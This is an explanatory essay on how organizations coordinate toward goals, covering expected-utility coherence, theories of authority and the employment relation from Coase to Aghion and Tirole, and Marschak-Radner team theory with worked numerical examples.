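# How organizations coordinate the pursuit of goals, and whether the result is coherent

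## What it means for an organization to pursue a goal

An organization is a group of people with a definite membership whose combined work is meant to achieve a common goal. Examples include companies, ministries, hospitals, armies and charities. Their members usually know and want different things, and few could achieve the goal alone. Sociologists, management researchers and organizational economists study how such groups get their members to work toward it. Organizational economics is the branch of economics that deals with why firms exist and how they work internally.

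*What's "New" About New Forms of Organizing?* (Puranam, Alexy and Reitzig, 2014) reduces the many definitions in the literature to four elements: more than one agent, boundaries that show who belongs, a goal for the system as a whole, and an expectation that members' efforts will contribute to that goal. Because the last element is only an expectation, a company whose staff pursue conflicting aims is still an organization, but a crowd or a network of acquaintances is not one if it has no goal. The definition covers a two-person partnership, a corporation, and each department inside the corporation, so a department can have its own goal while belonging to a larger organization with a different one.

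It is harder to say who has the goal. According to Scott and Davis (2015), the dominant view until the 1930s was that organizations were like machines, which someone had rationally designed for specific ends. Puranam and colleagues use a looser definition, in which the goal may be implicit and need not match the members' own goals. A factory worker may care about neither the company's profits nor the widgets she makes, and still contribute, within limits, in return for pay and other inducements. Goals can even develop without any member being particularly conscious of them, as in their example of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US federal development agency that the sociologist Philip Selznick described in 1957.

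In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March wrote, "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not." They saw the firm as a coalition whose conflicts stay partly unresolved, and the executive as a political broker who holds the coalition together, often with promises about policy. The economist Robert Gibbons, whose essay *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics* (2019) centres on that passage, gives the example of a business-school dean who wins a majority of the faculty by promising to favour strategy and organizations over finance and accounting. The school's direction then comes from a bargain, and another majority might have struck a different one.

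### Coordination problems and incentive problems

Suppose one office designs an aircraft's wings and another designs its body. Everyone in both offices wants an aircraft that flies, but the bolt holes do not line up because each office measured from a different reference point. This is a coordination problem, the difficulty of fitting members' actions together even when they all want the same result. An incentive problem arises when members want different results. For example, a salesperson who earns a commission on revenue might close a large order at a price below cost, perhaps knowing that the order hurts the company.

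Game theory has standard models for coordination problems and for problems of conflicting incentives. In a coordination game, the players gain by matching one another's choices, and once they have matched, nobody wants to switch. The difficulty is getting everyone to choose the same option. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both cooperate. More information helps in the coordination game but does not change the incentive to defect in the prisoner's dilemma. Puranam and colleagues accordingly treat coordination as a matter of information and what they call cooperation as a matter of rewards, and they hold that a failure in either is enough to break up the joint effort.

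Economists have paid more attention to motivation than to coordination. The management scholar Nicolai Foss remarked in *Coordination Problems in the Theory of the Firm* (2010) that many textbooks begin by naming both problems and then devote 95% of the space to motivation. He had suggested in *Coordination (Games) in Organizations* (2006) that one reason is that contract theorists seem to presume people without conflicts of interest would easily reach the best outcome. The aircraft offices are a counterexample, and Foss pointed to a long line of writers on organizations and leadership whose work contradicts the presumption.

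Gibbons draws a similar distinction between two founders of the field. Herbert Simon focused mainly on the limits of human reasoning, and asked how an organization can spread information and decisions among its members so that it does better than any of them could alone. March focused mainly on conflict, and asked why organizations can look less rational than the people in them. Gibbons thinks organizations can fit both descriptions, though he finds March's question more useful for understanding real ones.

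### Expected-utility maximization

To ask whether an organization is rational one needs a standard, and the usual one is the expected-utility maximizer, an agent whose choices all fit one utility function and one set of probabilities. A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The probabilities measure how likely the agent takes each state of the world to be. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities it could lead to, weighted by those probabilities:

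EU(a) = Σ P(s) × U(a, s), summed over all states s,

where P(s) is the probability of state s and U(a, s) is the utility of what happens if the agent does a and s turns out to be the case. The agent picks the act with the highest total.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the formula with an umbrella. The probability of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella is a nuisance but keeps the walker dry, so it has a utility of 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home has a utility of 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the walker should take the umbrella. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the walker ranks the outcomes in the same order, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4.4, compared with 4 for taking it. The choice therefore depends on the sizes of the gaps between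 outcomes as well as the order of the outcomes. The scale is arbitrary, so multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, doesn't change the advice, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change the weather.

Few people, and no companies, consult such a table for everything they do. The theory still applies widely because of a result that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944, which derives the numbers from preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia's companion entry on rivals to expected utility (2022) sets out the conditions this result places on an agent's preferences among lotteries, which are sets of possible outcomes with given probabilities.

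- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. It never finds them impossible to compare.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z.
- Continuity: if Y lies between X and Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y. No outcome is infinitely better or worse than the rest.
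- Independence: mixing two options with the same chance of the same third thing does not change their order. A company that prefers a plant in Spain to one in Poland must also prefer a coin toss between Spain and no plant to a coin toss between Poland and no plant.

If an agent's preferences meet all four conditions, there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. Leonard J. Savage extended the approach in 1954 to cases where the probabilities aren't given. His conditions yield both a utility function and a single set of probabilities from the agent's preferences alone.

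It is hard for an organization to act on a single set of probabilities. A bank might have two trading desks that deal in a contract paying $1 if interest rates rise. One desk thinks the chance is 30% and sells the contract to an outsider for 40 cents. The other thinks it is 70% and buys the same contract from the same outsider for 60 cents. Each desk expects to make 10 cents, but the bank loses 20 cents whether or not rates rise. Both desks want the bank to make money, so this is a coordination problem in the strict sense, and either desk alone might meet all the conditions above.

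Because the theory derives utility from preferences, an agent can also satisfy it without having any utility function in mind. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI and decision theory, gives the example of a hospital administrator who has $100m to spend and wants only to save as many lives as possible. He can buy a dialysis machine that saves three lives for $100,000, a liver transplant that saves one life for $1m, or any of many other options. If he is getting the most lives for the money, an observer can find a price per life, say $500,000, such that he took the options that cost less per life and refused those that cost more. If no price fits his choices, he could have saved more people with the same money. The administrator may find the idea of such a price repugnant and never think of one. He might just move money around until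 he sees no further improvement.

A firm could also behave as if it had a single utility function even if no employee, including the chief executive, holds that function or could write it down. Department heads follow their budgets and buyers follow purchasing rules, and the pattern of their choices may or may not fit such a function. On this reading, what a firm "prefers" is shorthand for that pattern. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, decision theorists disagree about whether even a single person's utility is anything more. Some think it measures a real quantity, such as strength of desire, while others, including most contemporary economists, treat it as a convenient way to represent preferences. The second view is much easier to defend for organizations, since Cyert and March could accept it and still deny that groups have goals.

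### Three grades of coherence

A group is coherent to the degree that all its choices fit one utility function and one set of probabilities. Coherence is highest under full expected-utility maximization, where every choice, in every unit and every year, fits the same function and probabilities.

Freedom from exploitation is a weaker requirement. A group meets it when no series of choices leaves it with a result worse, by its own standards, than another it could have had. Yudkowsky's example of an exploitable agent is a diner who prefers onions to pineapple on his pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. He pays a penny to swap mushroom for pineapple, then accepts onion, then mushroom, and ends with the slice he started with and a penny less. The bank with two desks fails in much the same way.

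*There are no coherence theorems* disputes some writers' claim that any system either acts like an expected-utility maximizer or throws resources away. The disagreement is mainly about whether a system must have complete preferences, meaning that it can compare any two options. A board that acts only when all its directors agree may be unable to rank two plans, yet never trade a plan for one that every director thinks worse.

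Bounded consistency is weaker still. An organization's choices fit one utility function within a unit, a period or a type of decision, but not across them. A firm might price risk one way throughout its insurance business and another way throughout its lending, or pursue growth under one chief executive and cash under the next.

### A test with two divisions

Suppose a company has $10m left to invest this year and two divisions that choose their projects separately. Division A turns down a $10m project that would be worth $1.5m net of all costs, including the cost of capital. Division B accepts a $10m project worth $0.4m net. The company would have gained $1.1m more by funding A's project instead of B's.

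No utility function that rises with the firm's profit fits both choices. The company ended up with $0.4m when it could have had $1.5m, so the function would have to rate $0.4m at least as high as $1.5m. The same conclusion follows from the hospital argument. A's project returns 15 cents of net value per dollar, and B's returns 4 cents. No single cutoff explains both decisions, because it would have to be above 15 cents to explain A's refusal and no higher than 4 cents to explain B's acceptance.

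Each division may still be completely consistent. A might reject every project that returns less than 20 cents on the dollar, while B accepts every project that returns more than 3 cents. The company would then have bounded consistency within each division. But judged by its profit, it would lack the two higher grades, because the same $10m could have brought in more.

The two net values must allow for risk, since the owners may prefer a safe $0.4m to a risky $1.5m. The projects should also be of equal size. Yudkowsky notes that an administrator with $4m left may rightly pass over a better option that costs $5m. Here both projects cost $10m, so a difference in cost can't justify the choices. Most important, someone has to set the goal beforehand. If B's project also opens a new market that the company wants for its own sake, the choices may fit a utility function over profit and market presence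 together. With enough freedom to add goals afterward, an observer could make almost any pair of choices look coherent, and passing the test would show nothing. A failed test also doesn't identify the cause. Perhaps neither division knew of the other's project, which is a coordination problem, or perhaps A's manager feared the blame if a good project went wrong, which is an incentive problem.

*Three Problems in Rationing Capital* (Lorie and Savage, 1955) is the classic treatment of how to divide a fixed sum among projects. The textbook answer, as in McGraw Hill's *Capital rationing models*, is to put all the projects in one list and choose the set with the highest total net value among those the available cash can cover.

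Companies more often try to get the same result with a common standard. They take a project if its expected return exceeds a required return, the "hurdle rate" (Gormsen and Huber 2025, *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment*). *Corporate Discount Rates* (2025), their study of large firms in several countries over 19 years, reports that most firms use just one rate. If the projects carry the same risk, divisions that all apply the same rate would not produce the pair of choices above. Where risks differ, a firm that applies one rate consistently can still invest badly, because the rate lets risky projects through too easily and holds safe ones back. *The WACC Fallacy* found that managers do fail to adjust the rate from project to project, although most finance textbooks require it. WACC is the weighted average cost of capital, the average return that a firm's lenders and shareholders require.

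Besides hurdle rates, organizations rely on authority and the employment contract, shared information, corporate culture, mission statements, targets, pay, budgets, internal prices, internal capital markets, the choice between central functions and separate divisions, and strategy, planned or not. Most organizations use nearly all of these at once, and different people usually designed them at different times. The question of coherence is whether the resulting choices fit one utility function, avoid exploitation without fitting one, or are consistent only within limits. Theorems settle part of this question for groups whose members each maximize expected utility. The question also arises for teams of AI agents, if the working paper *Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations* is right that the problems of organizing do not depend on what the members are made of.

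## Authority and the employment relation

Most organizations make daily decisions by authority, the accepted right of one member to choose another's actions within agreed limits. When a warehouse manager tells a packer to unload a truck, the packer does it without negotiating new pay. Economists found this hard to explain because, in their theory, prices direct people and materials to where they are worth most.

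### Why firms use orders instead of prices

In *The Nature of the Firm*, the British economist Ronald Coase (1937) asked why firms exist when prices can coordinate work without them. Within a firm, a workman moves from department Y to department X because his boss orders him to, not because X has begun to pay more. But in the Lancashire cotton industry, a weaver could work without a boss by renting power and floor space and getting looms and yarn on credit.

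Coase answered that using prices is costly, because buyers have to find out what the prices are and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. An employer replaces all those contracts with one, in which the worker agrees, for pay, to obey directions "within certain limits". A contract without such limits would be voluntary slavery, and English courts would not enforce it.

Uncertainty strengthens the case for employment. A buyer who wants help for a year cannot say in January what he will need in June. The worker may not much mind which of several jobs he does, but the choice matters a great deal to the buyer, who doesn't yet know which he will want. They therefore agree on the general kind of work, and the buyer fills in the details later. Coase thought this mattered more for labour than for goods, since a buyer of goods can usually state the main items in advance.

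Coase gave two main reasons why one enormous firm doesn't run the whole economy, even though orders save so much. As a firm grows, the cost of organizing one more transaction rises, and the person in charge makes more mistakes about where people and materials would do the most good. A firm therefore grows until organizing one more transaction inside it costs as much as leaving that transaction to the market or to another firm. Such mistakes also affect coherence, as with the company that funded the worse of its two divisions' projects.

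Coase doubted that firms exist because people like giving or taking orders. Workers who liked being directed would accept lower pay for it, but most people seemed to him to prefer being their own master. Bosses who liked directing others would give up income to do it, but most are instead paid for it. In a footnote he allowed an exception for some small shopkeepers, who reportedly earned less than their assistants.

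### What the worker sells

Fourteen years later, Herbert Simon formally modeled the employment contract in *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship*. He defined a boss as having authority over a worker if the worker lets the boss choose what the worker does. The worker will normally agree to this only if the boss chooses from a given set of actions. Simon called that set the worker's area of acceptance, and the worker will follow orders within it without renegotiating.

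An ordinary contract for services specifies a task and a price. An employment contract specifies a wage and an area of acceptance, the range of tasks the worker agrees to do, and the employer picks the task once the day's needs are known. Suppose a shop owner needs either task A or task B done each day and learns only that morning which one suits the day. Each suits half the time. The suitable task is worth 10 to the owner, and the other is worth 4. The worker would need at least 2 to make up for the effort of doing A, and 3 for B.

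If they fix the contract on A, the expected surplus, meaning the value to the owner less the cost to the worker, is

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 − 2 = 5.

Fixing it on B gives 4. Under employment the owner always orders the task that suits, so the surplus is

10 − (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 3) = 7.5.

The wage determines how the owner and the worker split the extra 2.5. If they had contracted for A at a price of 4, the owner would have kept 3 and the worker 2. Any daily wage between 4.5 and 7 would leave both better off than under that contract.

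The owner ignores the worker's effort when he gives an order, because he pays the same wage whatever the task. With A and B this does no harm, since the right task is worth 6 more than the wrong one and the efforts differ by only 1. But suppose there is also a task C, which is worth 10.5 to the owner on any day and requires an effort of 9 from the worker. The owner would order C every morning to gain an extra 0.5, and the surplus would fall to 1.5, less than the contract fixed on A would have produced. A worker who expected this would insist on a wage of at least 9, so the owner would keep at most 1.5. Both do better if the worker agrees to take orders only for A and B.

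Simon's argument for limits is weaker when the worker and owner can renegotiate after an order. A worker told to do C could offer to give up 1 of his wage to do A or B instead, and the owner would gain by agreeing. In *Employment as a Relational Obligation to Work* (2021), the economist Michael Raith argues that, under weak conditions, the parties should put a task under the employer's authority as long as it is sometimes worth doing. An order reveals something about how much the employer values the task, which makes it easier to bargain away from a bad order than toward a useful task that the contract leaves out. Employers can also pay more for burdensome tasks, as they do with overtime. Leaving out task C loses nothing because it is never worth doing in the example, but few tasks in real jobs are that clear-cut.

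The example also overstates the advantage of employment, because an owner and a freelancer who could easily agree on a task and a price each morning would reach the same surplus of 7.5. Employment is only better if daily bargaining sometimes fails. Raith explains that bargaining fails because only the buyer knows what the work is worth to him, and only the worker knows what it costs. A freelancer whose cost today is 6 might ask for 9, hoping the job is worth at least that much to the customer. If it is worth only 8, the customer refuses, and both lose a deal that would have helped them.

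An employee in the same position does the work because he has already agreed to. But he also does it on days when he loses more by working than the employer gains, perhaps because he needs the afternoon for a family matter. Both arrangements waste something, because when the parties fail to agree, the freelancer stays at home and the employee carries out the order, whether or not the work is worth doing. Employment wastes less if work is usually much more valuable than idleness.

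Raith concludes that the employee's duty to work matters more than the employer's power to choose among tasks. In his example, a freelance IT specialist and an employed one will both work on a database if the customer needs it, but the freelancer can decline or ask for a surcharge. Where many workers compete for each job, Raith finds that buying labour one task at a time works better, since somebody will probably accept a low price. He gives the ride service Uber as an example.

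### Why workers obey

Employers can seldom get a court to make someone work. Until 1875, British employers could have disobedient workers prosecuted under Master and Servant law. In Raith's model, the only sanction is dismissal, so a worker obeys an order only if the job is worth more to him than what he would gain by refusing.

In the shop, the worker's effort costs him 2.5 a day on average. Suppose he earns 2.6, has no other work to go to, and would get that day's wage even if he refused. Refusing to do B saves him 3 but loses him a job worth 0.1 a day after effort, so he has a reason to obey only if he expects the job to last at least thirty more days. At a wage of 3.5, three more days are enough. Raith calls the extra pay an "obedience wage premium", and it shrinks as the two sides deal with each other more often or care more about the future.

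To avoid paying the premium, an employer might hire freelancers even when employment would create more value. He might also hire employees when freelancers would create more value, because freelancers can use their private knowledge of their costs to get a better price, while patient employees will work for little more than their costs. Employees who have good offers elsewhere or would be difficult to replace are harder to command. According to Raith, earlier work showed that firms may need to give such employees more say over their own work to keep them from disobeying.

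### Williamson on hierarchy

From the 1970s onward, the American economist Oliver Williamson developed Coase's idea by trying to explain which transactions belong inside a firm. He started by assuming that people have bounded rationality, meaning that they try to reason well but cannot foresee or work out everything. He also assumed that some people are opportunistic and will mislead others or break a promise when it benefits them.

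Because of bounded rationality, long-term contracts are incomplete, meaning they don't cover every circumstance. Opportunism makes the gaps dangerous when one side has invested in something of little use elsewhere, a condition Williamson called asset specificity. Suppose a supplier spends $8m on dies that stamp body panels for one carmaker and would bring only $1m as scrap. Before the purchase, the carmaker can choose among many suppliers and the supplier among many customers. Afterward each is largely stuck with the other. If the design then changes in a way the contract doesn't cover, the carmaker can demand a lower price, knowing the supplier could lose up to $7m by walking away. A supplier that foresees this may buy cheaper, less suitable dies or refuse the business. Williamson's central prediction is that the more value would be lost if such a relationship ended, the more likely one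 firm is to own both stages of production.

Ownership helps because a common boss can decide what to do about the new design without first settling who pays for it. Williamson pointed out that the law supports the boss's decision. Courts will hear a dispute over price, delay or quality between two companies, but generally not between two divisions of one company, which have to work it out themselves or take it to headquarters for a final decision. *A Legal Basis for Workers as Agents* traces managers' control over employees to the common law, whose default rules support that control even if the contract doesn't spell it out.

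A superior's final say does not remove opportunism. A division manager can still exaggerate the cost of the new panels to his superior. But unlike an outside supplier, he can't take his superior to court or easily sell the panels to anyone else.

### Is a boss just another customer?

Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued in 1972 that employers have no special power. They compared an employer to a grocer's customer, who can tell the grocer to hand over tuna instead of bread and can "fire" him by shopping elsewhere. An employer who tells a secretary to type one letter before another is doing much the same, and if she refuses, his only remedy is also to stop dealing with her. On this view, employment is a continuing series of bargains that both sides find acceptable, and the concept of authority adds nothing to the explanation.

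Alchian and Demsetz explained firms by team production rather than authority. When two men lift a crate into a truck together, nobody can tell from the result how hard each one lifted, so each is tempted to slack. The team does better with a monitor who watches its members and can change who is on it. To give the monitor a reason to watch carefully, the team lets him keep whatever is left after paying everyone else. Because the theory is about incentives, it explains supervision better than it explains orders that tell willing workers which of two jobs to do.

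Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore gave an influential reply in the 1980s and 1990s that focused on who keeps the equipment when the relationship ends. A grocer who loses a customer still has his shop, stock and other customers, whereas a secretary who loses her job leaves behind the office, files and computer system. Because contracts are incomplete, someone must have the right to decide how to use an asset in cases the contract doesn't mention, and that right belongs to the owner.

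Suppose a courier earns 100 a day with a company's van and customer list, and could earn 60 without them. He would lose 40 a day if dismissed, so he will follow a good many orders to keep his job. If he owned the van and knew the customers himself, the threat of dismissal would be much weaker. Control of assets explains authority less well in a law firm or a software company, where partners and managers give orders even though a departing employee takes with him most of what makes him productive.

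Raith answers Alchian and Demsetz without relying on assets. An employee who refuses an order breaks an agreement, unlike a freelancer who turns down a job, and stands to lose the future benefits of employment. How much this differs from losing a customer depends mostly on the size of those benefits, which is why the wage premium matters.

Joe Mahoney, commenting on the blog post *Coase and Simon Got It Right, Alchian and Demsetz Got It Wrong* (2006), thought that asking who was right was the wrong question. If markets and contracts were complete, the parties would settle everything in the original agreement and have no need for authority. When contracts are incomplete, somebody has to decide what they leave open. No employment contract lists every task for every day, so Coase and Simon describe ordinary jobs better, though Alchian and Demsetz are right that the employer's power is limited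 to what the employee would lose by leaving.

### Formal and real authority

A boss with the right to decide may still leave the decision to someone else. Shareholders have limited control over their directors, directors often defer to the top executives, and the executives often approve whatever their divisions propose. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what the organization does. Real authority depends on information. A superior who knows little about a project will usually approve a subordinate's proposal, because she might choose something worse herself.

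In their model, a superior (the principal) and a subordinate (the agent) choose one project or none. The best project for the principal is worth B to her. The agent has his own favourite, perhaps because it helps his career, and it is worth a share α of B to her. Each of them can put effort into learning what the projects are worth. She succeeds with probability E and he succeeds with probability e. If she has formal authority, her expected payoff is

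E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − the cost of her effort.

When the superior knows the projects, she picks the one she prefers. When only the subordinate knows them, she approves his proposal. When neither knows them, no project goes ahead.

The more likely she is to learn the answer, the less he searches, because his search makes a difference only when hers has failed. Suppose B is 100 and α is 0.9, so she would get 90 from his favourite project. He cares much more about which project they choose and gets only a fifth of his full benefit from hers. Suppose also that his cost of searching rises with e so that he searches until e equals his expected gain from finding out, as a share of his full benefit. If she learns the answer half the time, he searches until e is 0.5, and she expects 50 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 90 = 72.5 before counting her own effort. If she is so busy that she learns it only a fifth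 of the time, he raises e to 0.8 and she expects more, 20 + 0.8 × 0.8 × 90 = 77.6.

But she may not be able to keep herself from looking, and he knows she can overrule him whenever she does. Giving him formal authority removes that worry. If her E stays at one half, he now searches until e is 0.9, and she expects 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 86. She gains from delegating here because their disagreement matters a lot to him and little to her. If his favourite were worth only 30 to her, she would expect 57.5 from keeping authority and only 32 from handing it over.

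Subordinates also gain real authority when a decision is urgent, when several superiors must all agree before overruling them, or when a superior has a reputation for staying out of small matters. Formal authority can reduce what a superior learns. A subordinate whose aims differ a lot from hers may withhold what he knows for fear that she will use it to choose a project he dislikes. Aghion and Tirole find that being subordinate may instead encourage him to share it if his aims are close to hers.

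Managers can delegate some of their authority without giving up all of it. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026), managers could keep authority, delegate it, or restrict what an informed worker could choose. Such a restriction resembles Simon's area of acceptance with the roles reversed, since it specifies which of the worker's choices the superior will accept.

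### Do people give up authority when it pays?

Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013), in *The Lure of Authority*, turned Aghion and Tirole's model into a game. Players acted as principal and agent, and each had a project that was best for them. The principal began with the right to choose the project, and the agent could only recommend one. Before either spent effort on learning what the projects would pay, the principal could hand this right to the agent and become the subordinate. If neither learned anything, both received only a small fallback payment.

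In an experiment by Fehr and colleagues, principals often kept authority when they would have earned more by giving it up. Players who held authority, whether they had kept or received it, put in more effort than was in their financial interest. A large share of subordinates put in too little, although they would also have earned money from finding a project. Fehr and colleagues infer that people value authority for reasons other than money. Some principals may have kept authority because they misjudged how hard the agent would work once in charge, but that would not explain why the players in control worked too hard. The experiment suggests that a manager may hold on to decisions at the organization's expense. It doesn't contradict Coase, who doubted that the wish to control others explains why firms exist.

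In a field experiment reported in 2021, Oriana Bandiera, Michael Best, Adnan Khan and Andrea Prat moved authority downward in the government of Punjab, Pakistan. The experiment covered about 600 officials who buy supplies for public offices in 26 districts. Some got more freedom from the monitors who approve purchases, and some got bonuses. The officials with more freedom paid prices about 9% lower, with no loss of quality. The gain was larger where monitors tended to hold up approvals until the end of the financial year. Bonuses did little, except where monitors approved purchases promptly. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the monitors who delayed were using their formal authority in a way that cost the government money.

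### How much consistency orders can give

In Simon's account, a worker doesn't need to share his employer's goal, or even know what it is. He needs to be able to tell whether an order falls within his area of acceptance, to care little which of those orders he gets, and to value the job enough to stay. He also has to fill gaps in the orders. When employees work to rule, following their instructions exactly and doing nothing more, output falls because they normally do much that no one tells them to do. Simon (1991), in *Organizations and Markets*, criticized economists who explained organizations only by self-interest and unequal information. He thought they left out, among other things, identification, which is members' adoption of the organization's aims as their own.

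If one person knew everything and gave all the orders, an organization's choices would be as coherent as that person's. Real authority weakens this coherence. In the example where the principal learns the answer half the time, the organization carries out her favourite project 50% of the time, the agent's favourite 25% of the time, and no project the rest of the time. Each of her decisions is sensible given what she knows, but when only the agent knows the projects, the organization picks the one worth 90 even though the agent knows about the one worth 100.

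The company with two divisions faces the same difficulty. Its head office has the authority to choose division A's project over division B's, but it can only do so if A sends the project up. If A's manager drops it first, the head office sees only B's proposal and approves it. The head office could search both divisions for good projects itself, but that would take up its managers' limited time, and division managers who expected their superiors to look over everything would have less reason to search for projects of their own.

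## Members who share a goal but not information

Even if the two division managers cared only about the company's profit, the company could fund the worse project for lack of information. In the 1950s, the economist Jacob Marschak began studying organizations that have this information problem but no incentive problem, and he and Roy Radner set out the theory in *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972).

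### Team theory

A team, in Marschak and Radner's sense, is a group whose members share a payoff and a prior (the probabilities they assign before observing anything) but observe different things. Real employees seldom fit this description. The economist Theodore Groves pointed out that people far down the hierarchy of a large organization may pursue objectives quite different from the organization's, especially when its leaders cannot monitor them. Marschak and Radner deliberately left out such conflicts so that any failure in their teams comes from information alone.

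Each member i observes something, yᵢ, about the state of the world s. A decision rule αᵢ gives the member's action for every observation he might make. The team looks for the list of rules with the highest value of

Σ P(s) × U(α₁(y₁), …, αₙ(yₙ), s), summed over all states s.

This is the formula for a single expected-utility maximizer, except that each member's action can depend only on what he himself has observed. It is as if the members met in the morning, agreed what each would do in every case, and then worked without communicating. The formula also gives the most the team should pay for extra information, which is the rise in its expected payoff from the better rules it could choose if a member observed more.

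### Improving one rule at a time

A team with many members has a great many lists of rules to compare. One shortcut is to improve one member's rule while keeping everyone else's fixed, move on to the next member, and stop when no single change helps. The rules are then person-by-person optimal. The best list always has this property, since otherwise the team could improve it by changing one rule.

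But a list can pass this test without being the best. Suppose two offices have each set a dial to 0, and both would do best at 10. The team's loss is (a₁ − 10)² + (a₂ − 10)² + 100 × |a₁ − a₂|, so each unit of mismatch adds 100. At 0 and 0 the team loses 200. If one office moves to 1 alone, the loss rises to 281. Neither office can reduce the loss by itself, although the loss would be zero if both moved to 10.

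In 1962 Radner found that such traps cannot occur if no member's action affects what another observes and the loss is a smooth, convex function of the actions, so that its graph is shaped like a bowl without creases. Given some technical requirements, person-by-person optimal rules are then the best the team can have. In a smooth bowl, a point from which no step north, south, east or west leads downhill is the bottom. The two offices' loss is also convex, but it has a crease along the line where their settings match, and they are stuck in it. *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018) describes one of Radner's technical requirements as too restrictive for some applications and reports weaker conditions that Krainak and colleagues found later.

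### Two shops that set their own prices

Suppose a chain has shops in two neighbouring towns. Each manager decides how many dollars to add to the usual price of some product, a₁ in one shop and a₂ in the other. The increases that would best suit the two towns are s₁ and s₂, and they can be negative. Customers also resent finding different prices, so the chain wants to minimize

(a₁ − s₁)² + (a₂ − s₂)² + k(a₁ − a₂)²,

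where k measures how much a mismatch matters. The conditions s₁ and s₂ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and each manager sees only his own.

The first manager does not know a₂, so he works with its average, E(a₂). Setting the derivative of his expected loss to zero gives

a₁ = (s₁ + k × E(a₂)) / (1 + k),

and the second manager's rule has the same form. Taking the average of both equations shows that E(a₁) and E(a₂) are zero, so each shop should choose a = s/(1 + k). These rules are person-by-person optimal. Since the loss is a smooth bowl and neither price changes what the other manager sees, Radner's condition makes them the best rules overall. The misfit with local conditions costs 2k²/(1 + k)² on average and the mismatch costs 2k/(1 + k)², which add up to 2k/(1 + k).

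If the managers telephone each other first, the first shop should choose ((1 + k)s₁ + k × s₂)/(1 + 2k), and the second shop should use the same formula with s₁ and s₂ swapped. The expected loss then falls to 2k/(1 + 2k). At k = 1, the call reduces the loss from 1.00 to 0.67, a gain of 0.33. If only one manager can pass on what he knows, the chain gets exactly half of this gain, whatever the value of k.

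| k | Each shop follows its own town | Both always keep the usual price | Best separate rules | Both managers know everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 8.00 | 2.00 | 1.60 | 0.89 |

Communication is worth 0.07 when k is 0.25 and 0.71 when k is 4. A single fixed price, like a uniform standard that a head office might set, is a poor choice when mismatches matter little, but it comes closer to the best separate rules as mismatches matter more.

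Now take k = 1 and a day on which s₁ and s₂ are both 1. Each shop raises its price by 0.5, and the chain loses 0.5. An observer who knows both towns would find this irrational, because raising both prices by 1 would suit each town perfectly and keep the prices equal. The loss would then be zero for every value of k, so no view about the relative importance of misfit and mismatch can explain the choice.

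The reason is that neither manager can tell this day from a worse one. Suppose each town's condition is either 1 or −1, with equal chances. On the half of days when the towns' conditions match, following local conditions exactly produces no loss, while the best rule loses 0.5. On the other half, following local conditions exactly puts the prices 2 apart and loses 4, while the best rule loses 1.5. On average, the best rule loses 1 and following local conditions exactly loses 2.

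The chain therefore maximizes expected utility in its choice of rules, even though its prices on a particular day look like a mistake. This limits what an outsider can conclude from the test with two divisions. A company that funds a project worth $0.4m over one worth $1.5m has certainly passed up a better project, but its reporting rules may still be the best available if more thorough reports would cost more than they save.

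Halving the local signal is right only because conditions in the two towns are unrelated. If they have a correlation of 0.5, each shop should follow two thirds of its signal at k = 1, since a manager who sees a high s can expect the other to see one too. The arithmetic stays simple for larger teams if the loss is quadratic and all the variables are normal (they follow the bell curve). Radner showed that linear rules, which multiply each observation by a fixed number, are then the best of all rules. The proof in *Multi-Objective Linear Quadratic Team Optimization* (2012) shows that the error left by the best linear rules, weighted by its effect on the team's loss, is uncorrelated with what each member saw. For normal variables uncorrelated means independent, so no other rule based on the same observations could reduce the error.

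Communication can be worth less per member in a large team. Arrow and Radner (1979), in *Allocation of Resources in Large Teams*, studied teams in which one manager with full information divides resources among many processes, while those who run the processes know only their local conditions. To see why this might work, suppose the chain has 100 shops, and each loses by departing from the chain's average price instead of a neighbour's. If local conditions are independent, the average barely moves, so a shop manager can predict it without calling anyone. With the same penalty (k = 1), full communication is worth 0.17 per shop when there are two shops but only about 0.004 when there are 100. A recession that hit every town at once would move the average, so the shops would again have something to learn from one another.

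### When an action is also a message

If the second manager learns about the first town from the first shop's price instead of by telephone, that price has to both suit the town and inform the second manager. Radner's condition then no longer holds, because one member's action changes what another observes. In 1968 the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen used an example with a very small team to show how much difference this makes.

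In the standard version of his problem, a number is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. Member A sees the number exactly and may shift it. Member B sees the shifted number with a random error of standard deviation 1 and has to guess what the shifted number is. The team's penalty is 0.04 times the square of A's shift plus the square of the error in B's guess.

The best linear rules cost the team 0.96. In one such pair, A shrinks the number by about 4% and B guesses a little below what he sees. If A instead moves every positive number to 4 and every negative one to −4, B can almost always tell which of the two he is looking at. His errors then add almost nothing to the total, which is about 0.37, while A's shifts add 0.36 on average. *Joint Communication and Control* (2024) credits this two-point rule to Witsenhausen. More landing points lower the cost further,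 and *Iterative Source-Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (2012) reached 0.1669, the lowest known at the time.

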